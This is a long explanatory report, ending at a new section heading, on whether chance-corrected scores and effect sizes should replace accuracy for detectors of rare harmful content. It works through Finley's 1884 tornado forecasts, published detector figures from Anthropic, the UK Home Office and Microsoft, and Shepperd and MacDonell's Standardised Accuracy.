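# Should chance-corrected scores and effect sizes replace accuracy for detectors of rare harmful content and misuse?

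## Rare harmful cases and what accuracy counts

Harmful-content detectors are programs that label items such as images, messages or whole conversations as harmful or harmless. Social networks, messaging services and AI companies use them to find illegal images, threats and attempts to misuse their products. The most familiar measure of a detector is its accuracy, the share of all items it labels correctly. Most of what these detectors look for is very rare, so a program that labels everything harmless is right almost every time. Weather forecasters had the same problem in 1884, and their textbooks still teach the case.

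### Finley's tornado forecasts

Twice a day from March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for eight hours. He counted a tornado forecast as correct if a funnel-shaped cloud then appeared within the district. The results he published that July looked very good. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) puts the share of correct forecasts at 94.3% for March and higher for every later period.

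Finley printed no table of hits and misses, so Murphy pooled his figures into one covering 2,803 forecasts. On 28 occasions Finley forecast a tornado and one came, and on 72 he forecast one and none came. On another 23 he forecast no tornado but one came, and on the remaining 2,680 he correctly forecast none. He was therefore right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time.

Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. A forecaster who answered "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right on 2,752 (98.2%), without "any study of the meteorological record". Gilbert thought Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, when "no tornado" was nearly always likely to be right.

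But a constant forecast of "no tornado" warns nobody. Finley predicted slightly more than half of the tornadoes that occurred, although 72% of his tornado warnings were false alarms, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research body. Whether his warnings were worth issuing depends on how the burden of a warning compares with the harm from a missed tornado. The constant forecast has the higher accuracy regardless of that comparison.

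### Detectors and their four counts

Two present-day detectors illustrate the parallel. The first is a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material in images, which OpenAI released in November 2026 and announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Services already compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators have verified, but an image that no investigator has seen has no fingerprint on file. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that for these images, a detector estimates whether the image might be abuse material. Social networks use such tools to filter uploads, and investigators use them to decide which cases to open first.

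*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the second, a system that OpenAI runs on ChatGPT conversations to flag signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania.

Detectors of both kinds typically give each item a score and flag those above a threshold the operator picks. A lower threshold misses fewer harmful items but raises more false alarms. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers scanning for child abuse in private messages, notes that reducing one of these errors typically increases the other, so each service can choose its own balance. The chosen threshold and its error rates are called the detector's operating point.

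Once the threshold is fixed, every item falls into one of four groups: harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, harmless and flagged, or harmless and passed. The four counts form the confusion matrix, and all the usual rates are ratios computed from them. The worked example here is Finley's forecasts, where a tornado corresponds to a harmful item and a tornado forecast to a flag.

| Quantity | Definition | Finley's value |
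|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | harmful items ÷ all items | 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Accuracy | correctly labelled items ÷ all items | 2,708 ÷ 2,803 = 96.6% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items | 28 ÷ 51 = 54.9% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items | 72 ÷ 2,752 = 2.6% |
| Precision | harmful items flagged ÷ all flagged items | 28 ÷ 100 = 28% |
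| Flag rate, f | flagged items ÷ all items | 100 ÷ 2,803 = 3.6% |

Many authors write "recall" or "detection rate" for the true positive rate. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, which matters a good deal when harmful items are rare. Finley's 72 false alarms are only 2.6% of the quiet occasions, which is his false positive rate, but they are 72% of his tornado forecasts, so his precision is 28%.

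### A running example

From here on, this report uses one invented detector as its example. It has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it works on traffic with a base rate of 0.1%. Among 100,000 items, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. The detector catches 90 of the harmful items, misses 10, and raises 999 false alarms on the harmless ones. The table also includes a never-flag detector, which passes every item and is the counterpart of Gilbert's constant forecaster.

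| Per 100,000 items | Running example | Never-flag detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 90 | 0 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless, flagged | 999 | 0 |
| Harmless, passed | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.9% |
| Flag rate | 1.09% | 0% |
| Precision | 8.3% | undefined |

A detector that catches nine harmful items in ten scores almost a full percentage point below one that catches none. A little algebra shows why. Accuracy is the true positive rate on the harmful share of the traffic plus the rate of correct passes on the harmless share:

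accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

The never-flag detector has an accuracy of 1 − π. Subtracting that from the line above leaves

accuracy − (1 − π) = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR

The first term on the right is the share of all items that are harmful and caught, and the second is the share that are false alarms. A detector therefore beats the never-flag detector on accuracy only if the harmful items it catches outnumber its false alarms, meaning its precision is above one half. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, a deficit of 44 in 2,803, so his accuracy was 1.6 points below the constant forecast's. The running example has a deficit of 909 in 100,000. To match the never-flag detector's accuracy without catching more harmful items, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly an eleventh of its current rate.

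Precision above one half is a strange requirement for a tool whose flags often go to a human reviewer. In the running example, reviewers would find one harmful item in every twelve flagged items they opened, compared with one in a thousand without the detector.

Accuracy also has a second defect. It multiplies the true positive rate by π, so when π is tiny, even a large change in how much harm the detector catches barely changes accuracy. The test results OpenAI published with its image detector offer a real case to apply this to. Rodriguez and colleagues report from them that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They add that the gap would carry over into use only if the test images are realistic.

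If the running example's true positive rate fell from 90% to 61.3%, the detector would miss about 39% of harmful items instead of 10%, but its accuracy would only fall from 98.99% to 98.96%. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.97% would bring accuracy back to 98.99%. An engineer who tuned the detector for accuracy alone would have no reason to notice that it was missing more cases of harm to children.

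### How rare harmful cases are

This argument depends on harmful items being as rare as the running example assumes, which can be checked against figures companies have recently published. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. These last two rates differ sevenfold because one counts users and the other counts messages, so a base rate means little without its unit. The target is much rarer for a detector that classifies single messages than for one that classifies a user's whole week.

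Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta credits the fall to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15% to 0.16% up to 0.20% to 0.21% because of world events. If better enforcement lowers prevalence, these figures describe the harmful content that remains after enforcement, and the share of harmful items among everything people try to post may well be higher.

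Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for signs that the chatbot was displacing users' own judgement. It found severe potential for distorting users' picture of reality in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, their value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and their actions in about 1 in 6,000. Cases it classed as mild were far more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The base rate can therefore change more than twentyfold depending on whether mild cases count as harmful.

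Anthropic measured the potential for harm and did not confirm whether harm occurred. It used an AI model to rate the conversations and checked the ratings against human labels, but even a small error rate can distort a count of such rare cases. If no conversation had been severe, a rater with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,300 would still have produced the first figure. The same problem is larger in the running example, where estimating the base rate by counting flags would give 1.09%, eleven times the true value. OpenAI similarly warns that, because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

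With those reservations, most of the published figures lie between 0.01% and 0.2%, and the running example's 0.1% is towards the upper end of that range. Some targets are much rarer: Microsoft identified 0.00027% of the items it processed in 2024 as child sexual abuse material. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) refers to hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter. Even a 1% false positive rate would produce a billion false alarms for every hundred billion harmless items.

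### What might stand in place of accuracy

Accuracy can rank a useless detector above a useful one, so the question is what a report should use instead. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls accuracy an important statistic because it estimates the probability that a prediction on a given data set is correct, and adds that it therefore depends strictly on how common each class is in that data set. Opitz also argues that no perfect measure can exist, because reducing a confusion matrix to one number always loses information. The dispute is then about which information readers of the report need most, and whether a single number should be used to convey it.

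There are five positions. The first is to keep reporting plain accuracy. The second is to adopt Standardised Accuracy, which Martin Shepperd and Stephen MacDonell proposed in 2012 for predictions of software cost. It measures how far a predictor's average error falls below that of random guessing, and comes with an effect size, to show how large the improvement is, and a randomisation test, to show whether luck could explain it. The third is to use a score designed for classification (Cohen's kappa, the Matthews correlation coefficient or balanced accuracy), on which a detector that ignores content earns no credit. The fourth is to report the true and false positive rates separately, together with the precision they imply at the base rate of real traffic. The fifth is to assign a loss to each kind of error and compare the detector's expected loss with that of flagging everything or flagging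 nothing, whichever is lower.

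## The case for reporting plain accuracy

Accuracy is easy for non-specialists to understand. As Opitz pointed out, it estimates the chance that a label is right, at least for items from the same source as the test. Its margin of error is easy to calculate, and for a detector that gets 96% of 300 test items right, it is about two percentage points either way. Readers can also work out the number of mistakes, since 96% accuracy on 10,000 items means 400 wrong labels.

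Accuracy also leaves its publisher few choices. Correcting a score for guessing requires deciding how the guesser behaves, and weighting errors by their harm requires deciding how bad a missed threat is compared with a false accusation. A company could make either choice to flatter its own product. The correction for guessing may not change much anyway, because subtracting a fixed baseline changes the numbers but leaves detectors tested on the same items in the same order. For example, if a detector that never flags anything scores 60% on a test set, a detector with 80% accuracy has closed half of the gap to a perfect score, and one with 90% has closed three quarters.

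On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, accuracy needs no correction at all. It becomes the plain average of the two rates of correct labels:

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) ÷ 2

When half the examples in a test set are harmful, flagging everything, flagging nothing and tossing a coin all score about 50%, so readers can easily see how much better a detector does than these baselines. If a miss and a false alarm also do equal damage, the total damage is proportional to the number of errors, so the most accurate detector is the best one to use.

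Accuracy can be defended even when it ranks the never-flag detector above the running example. The running example makes 1,009 mistakes per 100,000 items and the never-flag detector makes 100. If every flag led straight to a closed account or a police report, someone might reasonably consider a false alarm as bad as a miss. On that view, 999 false accusations outweigh 90 catches, and the never-flag detector should rank first. The ranking looks absurd only to people who think a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as most people do when a false alarm takes a minute of a reviewer's time.

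"The chance that a label is right" averages over "pass" and "flag" labels, which differ greatly in how often they are right. In the running example, the chance is 98.99% overall, but 99.99% for items the detector passes and only 8.3% for items it flags. A reviewer who opens a flagged item needs the 8.3% figure. The claim that everyone understands accuracy is also doubtful, because three public announcements have used the word for three different quantities.

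### A nuclear classifier and its test prompts

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers, then gave the company a list of warning signs that they could share without revealing secrets.

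The company tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign, and the NNSA checked the scores against the expected labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts and that the company avoided real conversations to protect users' privacy.

The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Together these three figures reveal how many of the prompts were harmful. With no false alarms, every error is a miss, so the overall error rate is the harmful share of the test set multiplied by the miss rate:

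1 − 0.962 = π × (1 − 0.948)

π = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful (between 71% and 75%, allowing for rounding), so a program that flagged every prompt would have been about 73% accurate. The classifier did far better, at 96%, but readers who assumed an even split would have compared that score with 50%.

The mix matters more for false alarms. In the first section, harmful items were so rare that a large rise in misses barely changed accuracy. Here harmless prompts are the minority, so a rise in false alarms has little effect on it. Suppose the classifier had flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Its accuracy would have fallen from 96.2% to 95.9%, and the reported figure would still have been 96%. But in traffic with the running example's base rate of 0.1%, the same 1% would mean 999 false alarms for every 95 harmful conversations caught. A test with only about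 80 harmless prompts could easily miss a false positive rate of that size, since zero errors in so few trials is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second stage, which the company calls hierarchical summarization, reviewed flagged conversations in groups and, with that extra context, correctly identified these as harmless.

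The company concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that artificial prompts fail to capture. It also reported that the classifier caught test queries from its own red-teamers (staff who deliberately try to provoke misuse), who did not know it was running. However, it published no error rates for real traffic, so outsiders cannot tell how much the second stage had to correct. A stage that reviews only flagged conversations can clear false alarms but cannot catch harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

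To its credit, Anthropic gave the detection rate and the false positive result alongside the accuracy, which makes the calculation above possible. Even so, at least one newsroom misread them. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* to say that the tool had labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign, not 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful. At a base rate of 0.1%, the correct reading means about five missed conversations in every 100,000, while the mistaken one would have meant about 5,200 false alarms.

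### Fifty videos in a million

In February 2018 the UK government announced a tool for finding propaganda videos from Daesh, or Islamic State. According to the Home Office press release *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, tests had shown that the tool could detect "94% of Daesh propaganda with 99.995% accuracy", and out of a million randomly selected videos, only 50 would need human review.

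Fifty in a million is 0.005%, exactly the gap between 99.995% and 100%. The "accuracy" therefore looks like one minus the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless videos that the tool does not flag. The word may still be correct, since the two quantities are almost equal when harmful videos are very rare. But then the 99.995% would hardly change if the tool caught no propaganda.

The Home Office did not say how common Daesh videos were, so the table below uses four assumed base rates. It treats the 94% as the true positive rate and 0.005% as the false positive rate.

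| Daesh videos per million (assumed) | Tool's accuracy | Never-flag detector's accuracy | Tool's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 99.9999% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.999% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.994% | 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 99.989% | 99.9% | 95% |

If ten videos per million were propaganda, the tool would catch 9.4 of them on average and raise 50 false alarms, a precision of about 16%. (If the 50 videos flagged for review include the real propaganda, precision is about 19%.) A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.999%, slightly higher than that of the government's tool.

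The table also shows accuracy falling slightly even as the tool's flags become far more trustworthy, with precision rising from 2% in the top row to 95% in the bottom one. The government intended the tool for any platform, especially smaller ones with few resources, and counted more than 400 platforms that Daesh supporters had used in 2017. A small site that those supporters targeted heavily could have had a much higher base rate than a large one, and so could have relied on the flags much more, but both would have seen the same 99.995% figure. The estimate of 50 videos per million was more useful, because a platform could multiply it by its own uploads to work out how many reviewers to hire.

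### Microsoft's 88%

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let courts or independent authorities order online services to scan for child sexual abuse. The orders could cover grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child for sexual purposes. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) describes detection technologies as having "a high degree of accuracy" and gives the 88% accuracy of Microsoft's grooming detector as its example.

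The figure comes from an annex to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). According to the annex, the tool rates text conversations on a series of characteristics and estimates the probability that each one is grooming, and each company sets its own threshold for review. The annex's only sentence on performance gives the 88% accuracy that Microsoft reported from running the tool on its own services.

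A footnote in the proposal explains that of every 100 conversations the tool flags, human reviewers can exclude 12, which never reach the police. So 88% is the tool's precision, and calling it accuracy understates how often the tool is right. An accuracy of 88% would mean 12,000 wrong labels in every 100,000 conversations. If 0.1% of those conversations involved grooming, and a detector caught 90% of them with a precision of 88%, it would raise about 12 false alarms and miss 10 cases in the same 100,000 conversations, giving it an accuracy of 99.98%.

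A detector that caught only one grooming conversation in a hundred could have the same 88% precision if it flagged just the most blatant cases. The annex gives no detection rate for Microsoft's tool, but it reports that an image classifier from Thorn, a US non-profit that builds child-safety software, found 80% of the abuse material in the data set at 99.9% precision. It also attributes "a high level of accuracy" to PhotoDNA, a tool that matches images against known abuse material, citing an estimated false positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion. Within a few pages, the annex uses "accuracy" to mean a false positive rate for one product and precision for another.

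Readers outside Brussels had little chance of telling these apart. Computer Weekly's *EU plans to police child abuse raise fresh fears over encryption* reported the 88% as "success rates", and the children's charity Terre des Hommes called it an "accuracy rate" in a factsheet.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy authorities, raised a more basic objection in their joint opinion on the proposal. They complained that nobody had published the tests or benchmarks behind the vendors' figures, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests or judge the results. They considered a 12% failure rate a high risk for people whom the tool wrongly flagged, and doubted that companies could afford to review so many false positives. Their doubt about reviewing is weaker if the 12% applies only to flagged conversations, since the workload then depends on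 how many conversations the tool flags. But the authorities also asked for comparable false positive and false negative rates, which precision alone does not provide.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposal for a regulation laying down the rules* (2023) concluded that companies could not use grooming detection on a large scale without high error rates. It noted that developers had mainly tested such tools in English, and that Microsoft itself had advised against using the 88% figure in EU policy discussions.

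European Commission officials repeated the 88% figure in *Comments of the services of the Commission*, a response to a draft of that study, and stressed that it applied before human review. They explained that the rate compares false positives with the messages flagged for review, not with all the messages checked. They added that a planned EU centre would filter out obvious mistakes before reports reached the police.

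This settles what the 88% measured, but not how Microsoft measured it or how much grooming the tool missed. The same reply also creates a new confusion by saying that detectors of new abuse images can reach 99.9% accuracy, "meaning a 0,1% false positive rate". If 99.9% is precision, as it was for Thorn's classifier, and 0.1% of items are such images, then a detector that finds 80% of them raises fewer than one false alarm per million items. A false positive rate of 0.1% would instead produce about 1,000.

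No better evidence on the grooming tool has appeared since. Microsoft (2020) has replaced its original post about the technique with a notice that the information is out of date. In *Leak on chat control*, Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the proposal, called the manufacturer's error rate unverifiable. He has since noted that, in a later EU evaluation, Microsoft described its data as insufficient to calculate an error rate.

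### What accuracy needs beside it

All three announcements would have been clearer if they had included the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the make-up of the test set, including where the items came from. Readers could then use the formula from the first section to recompute accuracy for any base rate and see whether the detector would still beat always giving the same answer. The nuclear classifier's announcement came closest to providing this information. It left out the share of harmful prompts, but readers could calculate that from the figures it gave. The grooming figure was the furthest off, because readers cannot calculate a detection rate from precision alone.

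Accuracy is fair to report alongside those other figures, and it is a good summary on a balanced test where both kinds of error are equally serious. It adds no new information about the detector once the other figures are given, but it is an easy starting point for newcomers and lets careful readers check that the published numbers are consistent. The risk is that people quote it alone, as they did with the 96% and the 88%. For rare harms, a publisher who expects readers to remember only one number has good reason to choose a different one.

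## The case for Standardised Accuracy

Standardised Accuracy (SA) comes from research on predicting how much work a software project will take before a company commits to it. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on systems that make these predictions. In *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*, Shepperd and MacDonell (2012) complained that the results contradicted each other.

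Shepperd and MacDonell pointed to reviews that had tried to pool the evidence. One covered 15 studies that compared formal models with expert judgement. The models did better in five, the experts did better in five, and five found no difference. Another covered 20 comparisons between regression, which fits an equation to past projects, and estimation by analogy, which predicts from the past projects most similar to the new one. Analogy did better in nine, regression did better in seven, and four were ties. Shepperd and MacDonell thought poor ways of scoring predictions were partly to blame for these mixed results, and they proposed Standardised Accuracy (SA) as a replacement.

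### The trouble with relative error

The usual score was the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE). For each project, a researcher divides the absolute difference between actual and predicted effort by the actual effort. MMRE is the average of these ratios, and a lower figure is supposed to mean a better predictor. Shepperd and MacDonell used two projects to show the flaw in this score.

| | Actual effort | Predicted effort | Absolute error | Relative error |
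|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 900% |
| Project 2 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Both predictions miss by 90, but the overestimate counts ten times as much as the underestimate. An underestimate's relative error can't exceed 100%, because predictions don't go below zero, but an overestimate's has no limit. Choosing the predictor with the lowest MMRE therefore tends to favour one that predicts too low, in a field where estimates in practice are already too optimistic.

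MMRE has its own version of the never-flag detector, a program that predicts zero effort for every project. Such a program would have an MMRE of exactly 100%. Random guessing scored 237% on one of the data sets that Shepperd and MacDonell examined, so by this measure always predicting zero is better than guessing at random.

Both authors had criticised MMRE before. In Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001), they argued that users care about the deviation relative to the estimate, which is the figure they have, whereas MMRE divides the deviation by the actual effort.

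Relative error has some merit, because a 90-hour overrun ruins a 10-hour job but barely matters on a 10,000-hour one. Shepperd and MacDonell accepted that the choice of measure would depend on what users want, but they still ended by urging colleagues to stop using MMRE.

### How the score works

Standardised Accuracy starts from the mean absolute residual (MAR), the average of the absolute errors, which is often called the mean absolute error. MAR treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but it is hard to interpret alone. An average error of 300 hours might be excellent for large projects but dreadful for small ones.

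Shepperd and MacDonell therefore compared each predictor with a random guesser. For every project in the data set, the guesser draws another project at random and offers its actual effort as the prediction. It uses no information about the project in hand, only the spread of efforts in the data. One pass through the whole data set gives one MAR for guessing. The researcher repeats this many times, typically 1,000, and takes the average as the baseline:

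SA = 1 − (MAR of the predictor ÷ average MAR of random guessing)

A perfect predictor scores 100% and one that only matches guessing scores 0%. A negative score means the predictor is worse than guessing, which Shepperd and MacDonell called "worrisome".

The 1,000 runs also show how well guessing can do by luck. Shepperd and MacDonell took the 5% quantile of the runs, the MAR that only one run in twenty beats. Guessing has less than a one in twenty chance of matching a predictor with a lower MAR than this. This randomisation test needs no assumptions about how project efforts are distributed.

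The last part of the framework is an effect size, Glass's Δ, which measures the improvement in standard deviations:

Δ = (average MAR of guessing − MAR of the predictor) ÷ standard deviation of guessing's errors

They interpreted Δ using the psychologist Jacob Cohen's labels, in which about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Their formula does not specify which standard deviation to use, but their worked figures show that they meant the spread of the errors on individual projects. The averages of whole runs vary much less, so using their spread would produce a far larger Δ.

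With these tools, a researcher can check whether a predictor beats random guessing, whether any advantage over a rival could be due to chance, and whether that advantage is large enough to matter in practice. To compare two real predictors, Shepperd and MacDonell used standard significance tests on the absolute errors.

### Three published results revisited

They then applied the framework to three published studies. Shepperd had co-written all of them, and wanted to show that he was as "culpable" as anyone else in the field. The two authors picked the studies for convenience, so the results can't show how common such problems are, though they said examples were "depressingly easy" to find.

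| Data set and method | MAR | MMRE | SA | SA at the 5% quantile of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson: variant of analogy | 331.6 | 99% | −17% | 26% |
| Atkinson: regression to the mean | 291.6 | 84% | −3% | 26% |
| Telecom1: analogy | 136.0 | 38.8% | 49.5% | 25.3% |
| Telecom1: regression | 124.7 | 85.6% | 53.7% | 25.3% |
| Desharnais: analogy | 2,265 | 52% | 45.4% | 13.9% |
| Desharnais: analogy with selected features | 1,794 | 46% | 56.8% | 13.9% |
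| Desharnais: analogy with selected features and projects | 1,346 | 31% | 67.6% | 13.9% |

The 2005 Atkinson study used a small set of telecoms projects to test a method that pulls predictions towards the average. It correctly reported that this method beat a variant of estimation by analogy, but both had a worse MAR than random guessing, which typically scored 283. On MMRE, the winning method instead looked slightly better than guessing, at 84% against 86.2%. Shepperd and MacDonell added that the study had used an unusual version of both methods, so the result does not show that either one performs badly in general.

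On Telecom1, which method scores better depends on the measure. The original 1997 paper preferred analogy because analogy's MMRE was less than half that of regression. Regression was slightly ahead on MAR and SA. A significance test on the errors gave p = 0.714, so the data give no good reason to prefer either method. A modest difference could still exist, because 18 projects are too few to reveal one.

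A single project accounts for much of the disagreement. It took 992 units of effort, and analogy predicted 123. This error of 869, analogy's largest, makes up about 35% of its total absolute error over the 18 projects. But because it was an underestimate, its relative error was under 90%, only about an eighth of the total used to calculate analogy's MMRE. SA also has a weakness, because an average of absolute errors can depend heavily on one very large project.

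The Desharnais study, from 2002, compared ordinary estimation by analogy with two refined versions on 77 projects. One refined version searched for the most useful features to compare, and the other also discarded unhelpful past projects. All three methods clearly beat guessing, and the refined versions' improvements over ordinary analogy were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and p < 0.0001). But Shepperd and MacDonell were unimpressed by the effect sizes. Against guessing, Δ was 0.446 for ordinary analogy and 0.558 and 0.664 for the refined versions, so even the best was only "medium". Against ordinary analogy, Δ was 0.177 and 0.345 for the refined versions. They judged the smaller gain too slight to justify a preference and the larger one only marginally worthwhile.

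That verdict depends on Cohen's labels, which fit this setting poorly. Dividing the formula for Δ by the formula for SA shows that the two are proportional on any given data set:

Δ = SA × (average MAR of guessing ÷ standard deviation of guessing's errors)

On the Desharnais data, guessing has a MAR of 4,149 hours and a standard deviation of 4,220, so Δ is 0.98 times SA, and a perfect predictor would have a Δ of 0.98. The best method's 0.664 is about two thirds of that maximum, so the label "medium" understates it. The most refined method cut the average error of ordinary analogy by 41%, from 2,265 hours to 1,346. A company might well value that reduction, even though its Δ counts as a small effect.

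The randomisation test has a limitation too, because it gets easier to pass as the data set grows (see the last column of the table). On the 16 Atkinson projects, a predictor needed an SA of 26% to rule out luck, compared with 13.9% on the 77 Desharnais projects. *Are Comprehensive Quality Models Necessary for Evaluating Software Quality?* (2017) applied the same test to predictions of how easy 1,994 open-source programs would be to maintain, where the threshold was only 2.39%. Luck averages out over a large data set, so almost any predictor with some merit will pass.

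### Correcting the baseline

Random guessing, the baseline for Standardised Accuracy, generally has a larger error than always predicting the sample mean. Shepperd and MacDonell mistakenly wrote that the first error converges on the second over many runs. Suppose three projects take 10, 55 and 100 hours. For the 55-hour project, guesses of 10 and 100 average out to the right answer, but each is wrong by 45 hours. Across all three projects, always predicting 55 gives an average error of 30 hours, while drawing at random from the three values gives 40.

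The gap is large on real data. *Chapter 6 Measures of Evaluation in Software Engineering*, from an online textbook, lists the efforts of the 16 Atkinson projects and simulates the guesser on them. The simulated guesser has an average error of 281, while always predicting the projects' mean effort, 456, gives an average error of about 201.

The textbook also includes code for a second correction, by Langdon, Dolado and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Mean Absolute Error of Baseline Predictor, MARP0*. They noticed that the original guesser never draws the project it is trying to predict, which excludes some guesses that would have been correct. This makes the baseline slightly too large and SA slightly too generous. They also showed that simulation is unnecessary for the average, because it is practical to compute it exactly on data sets of the usual size. *Bellwethers* (2017), a study of whether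 data from one software project can support predictions about others, gives the formula. For n projects with efforts y₁ to yₙ, it is

exact baseline = (2 ÷ n²) × the sum of |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all pairs of projects

Each pair counts twice because either project's value can be the guess for the other. Of the n² possible draws, n give a project its own value, so their error is zero. The original scheme leaves these draws out, which multiplies the baseline by n ÷ (n − 1).

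For the Atkinson projects, the exact baseline is 264, and multiplying it by 16/15 gives the simulated 281. Using the exact baseline lowers the SA scores of the two methods from −17% and −3% to about −26% and −11%. The original scheme makes some sense, since a real predictor doesn't have the actual value for the project it is predicting, and with thousands of items the two baselines are almost identical. Researchers still need the random runs to find the 5% quantile, because the exact formula gives only the average.

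The error about the mean matters more. Against the exact baseline, a program that ignored everything about the projects and predicted 456 for every Atkinson project would have an SA of about 24%, just short of the 26% that Shepperd and MacDonell required as evidence of real prediction. A positive SA therefore shows that a predictor's errors are smaller than those of random guessing, but not that it has learned anything about individual cases. Gilbert raised much the same problem in 1884 with his constant forecaster.

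### Uptake and rival baselines

Many later researchers have used the framework largely as intended. Azzeh, Nassif and Minku (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Ensemble Adjustment Methods for Analogy-Based Effort Estimation*, used it to screen 40 variants of estimation by analogy on eight data sets. They combined only variants that beat random guessing and had a Δ above 0.5. On a data set of 499 projects, one family of variants did worse than guessing. *On the Value of Project Productivity for Early Effort Estimation* (2022) also adopted SA and Δ, citing the bias in relative error.

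Elsewhere SA has a smaller role. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), a replication of an earlier study, discusses all its results in terms of mean absolute error and puts SA in an online appendix. MMRE has also remained in use despite the plea to abandon it. *Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2022) cites an overview of 14 literature reviews which found that 78% of the underlying studies used MMRE, though many of those studies may be older than SA. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025) still includes MMRE among its criteria. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the size of programming tasks, evaluates it by mean and median absolute error, and compares it with established methods.

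Some researchers have kept the name SA but replaced the random draw with another baseline. Xia, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Health Indicators for Open Source Projects (using Hyperparameter Optimization)*, predicted monthly activity, such as the number of code changes, in 1,159 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their baseline is the median of previous months' values. They found the arguments for SA "compelling" but also reported relative error so that they could compare their results with those of human experts, whose relative error earlier work had put at about 30% on some estimation tasks.

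A median is a sensible baseline for a series of months, and usually harder to beat than random guessing. But scores that use different baselines are not comparable. On the Atkinson projects, always predicting the median effort gives an average error of about 198. A method with an average error of 150 would have an SA of 43% against the exact random baseline and 24% against the median. One attraction of random guessing was that every study could use it as the baseline. That advantage disappears once authors choose their own baselines, and readers then need to know which one each score uses.

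### From project costs to classifiers

SA is appealing for harmful-content detectors because the score already includes a baseline. Readers of Anthropic's announcement had to work out for themselves that a program that flagged every test prompt would have scored about 73%. A negative SA would also show even a casual reader that something was wrong.

Shepperd and MacDonell restricted their paper to predictions of quantities, but wrote that they "see no reason why" classifiers "are fundamentally different". They argued that any prediction system should outperform one that ignores the details of each case, whether it predicts a number of hours or a label. They also noted that researchers on classifiers already had a similar benchmark, the diagonal line on a chart that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. A detector on that line flags the same share of harmful items as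 of harmless ones, as it would if it flagged at random.

However, they did not propose using the SA formula for classifiers. They wrote that classifiers need accuracy statistics derived from the confusion matrix, such as the F-measure, which combines precision with the true positive rate. They expected the procedure to carry over: compare with guessing, allow for luck and check that the gain is large enough to matter. Anyone who applies SA directly to yes-or-no labels has to decide how the guesser should behave when there are only two answers and one is very rare.

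*Bellwethers* illustrates the division in practice. It uses SA for predictions of effort, but for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code contains a defect, it switches to a score that combines the true positive rate with the share of harmless items passed:

G = 2 × TPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ (TPR + 1 − FPR)

This score involves no random guesser, yet it gives the running example 94% and the never-flag detector zero.

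## The case for kappa, the Matthews coefficient and balanced accuracy

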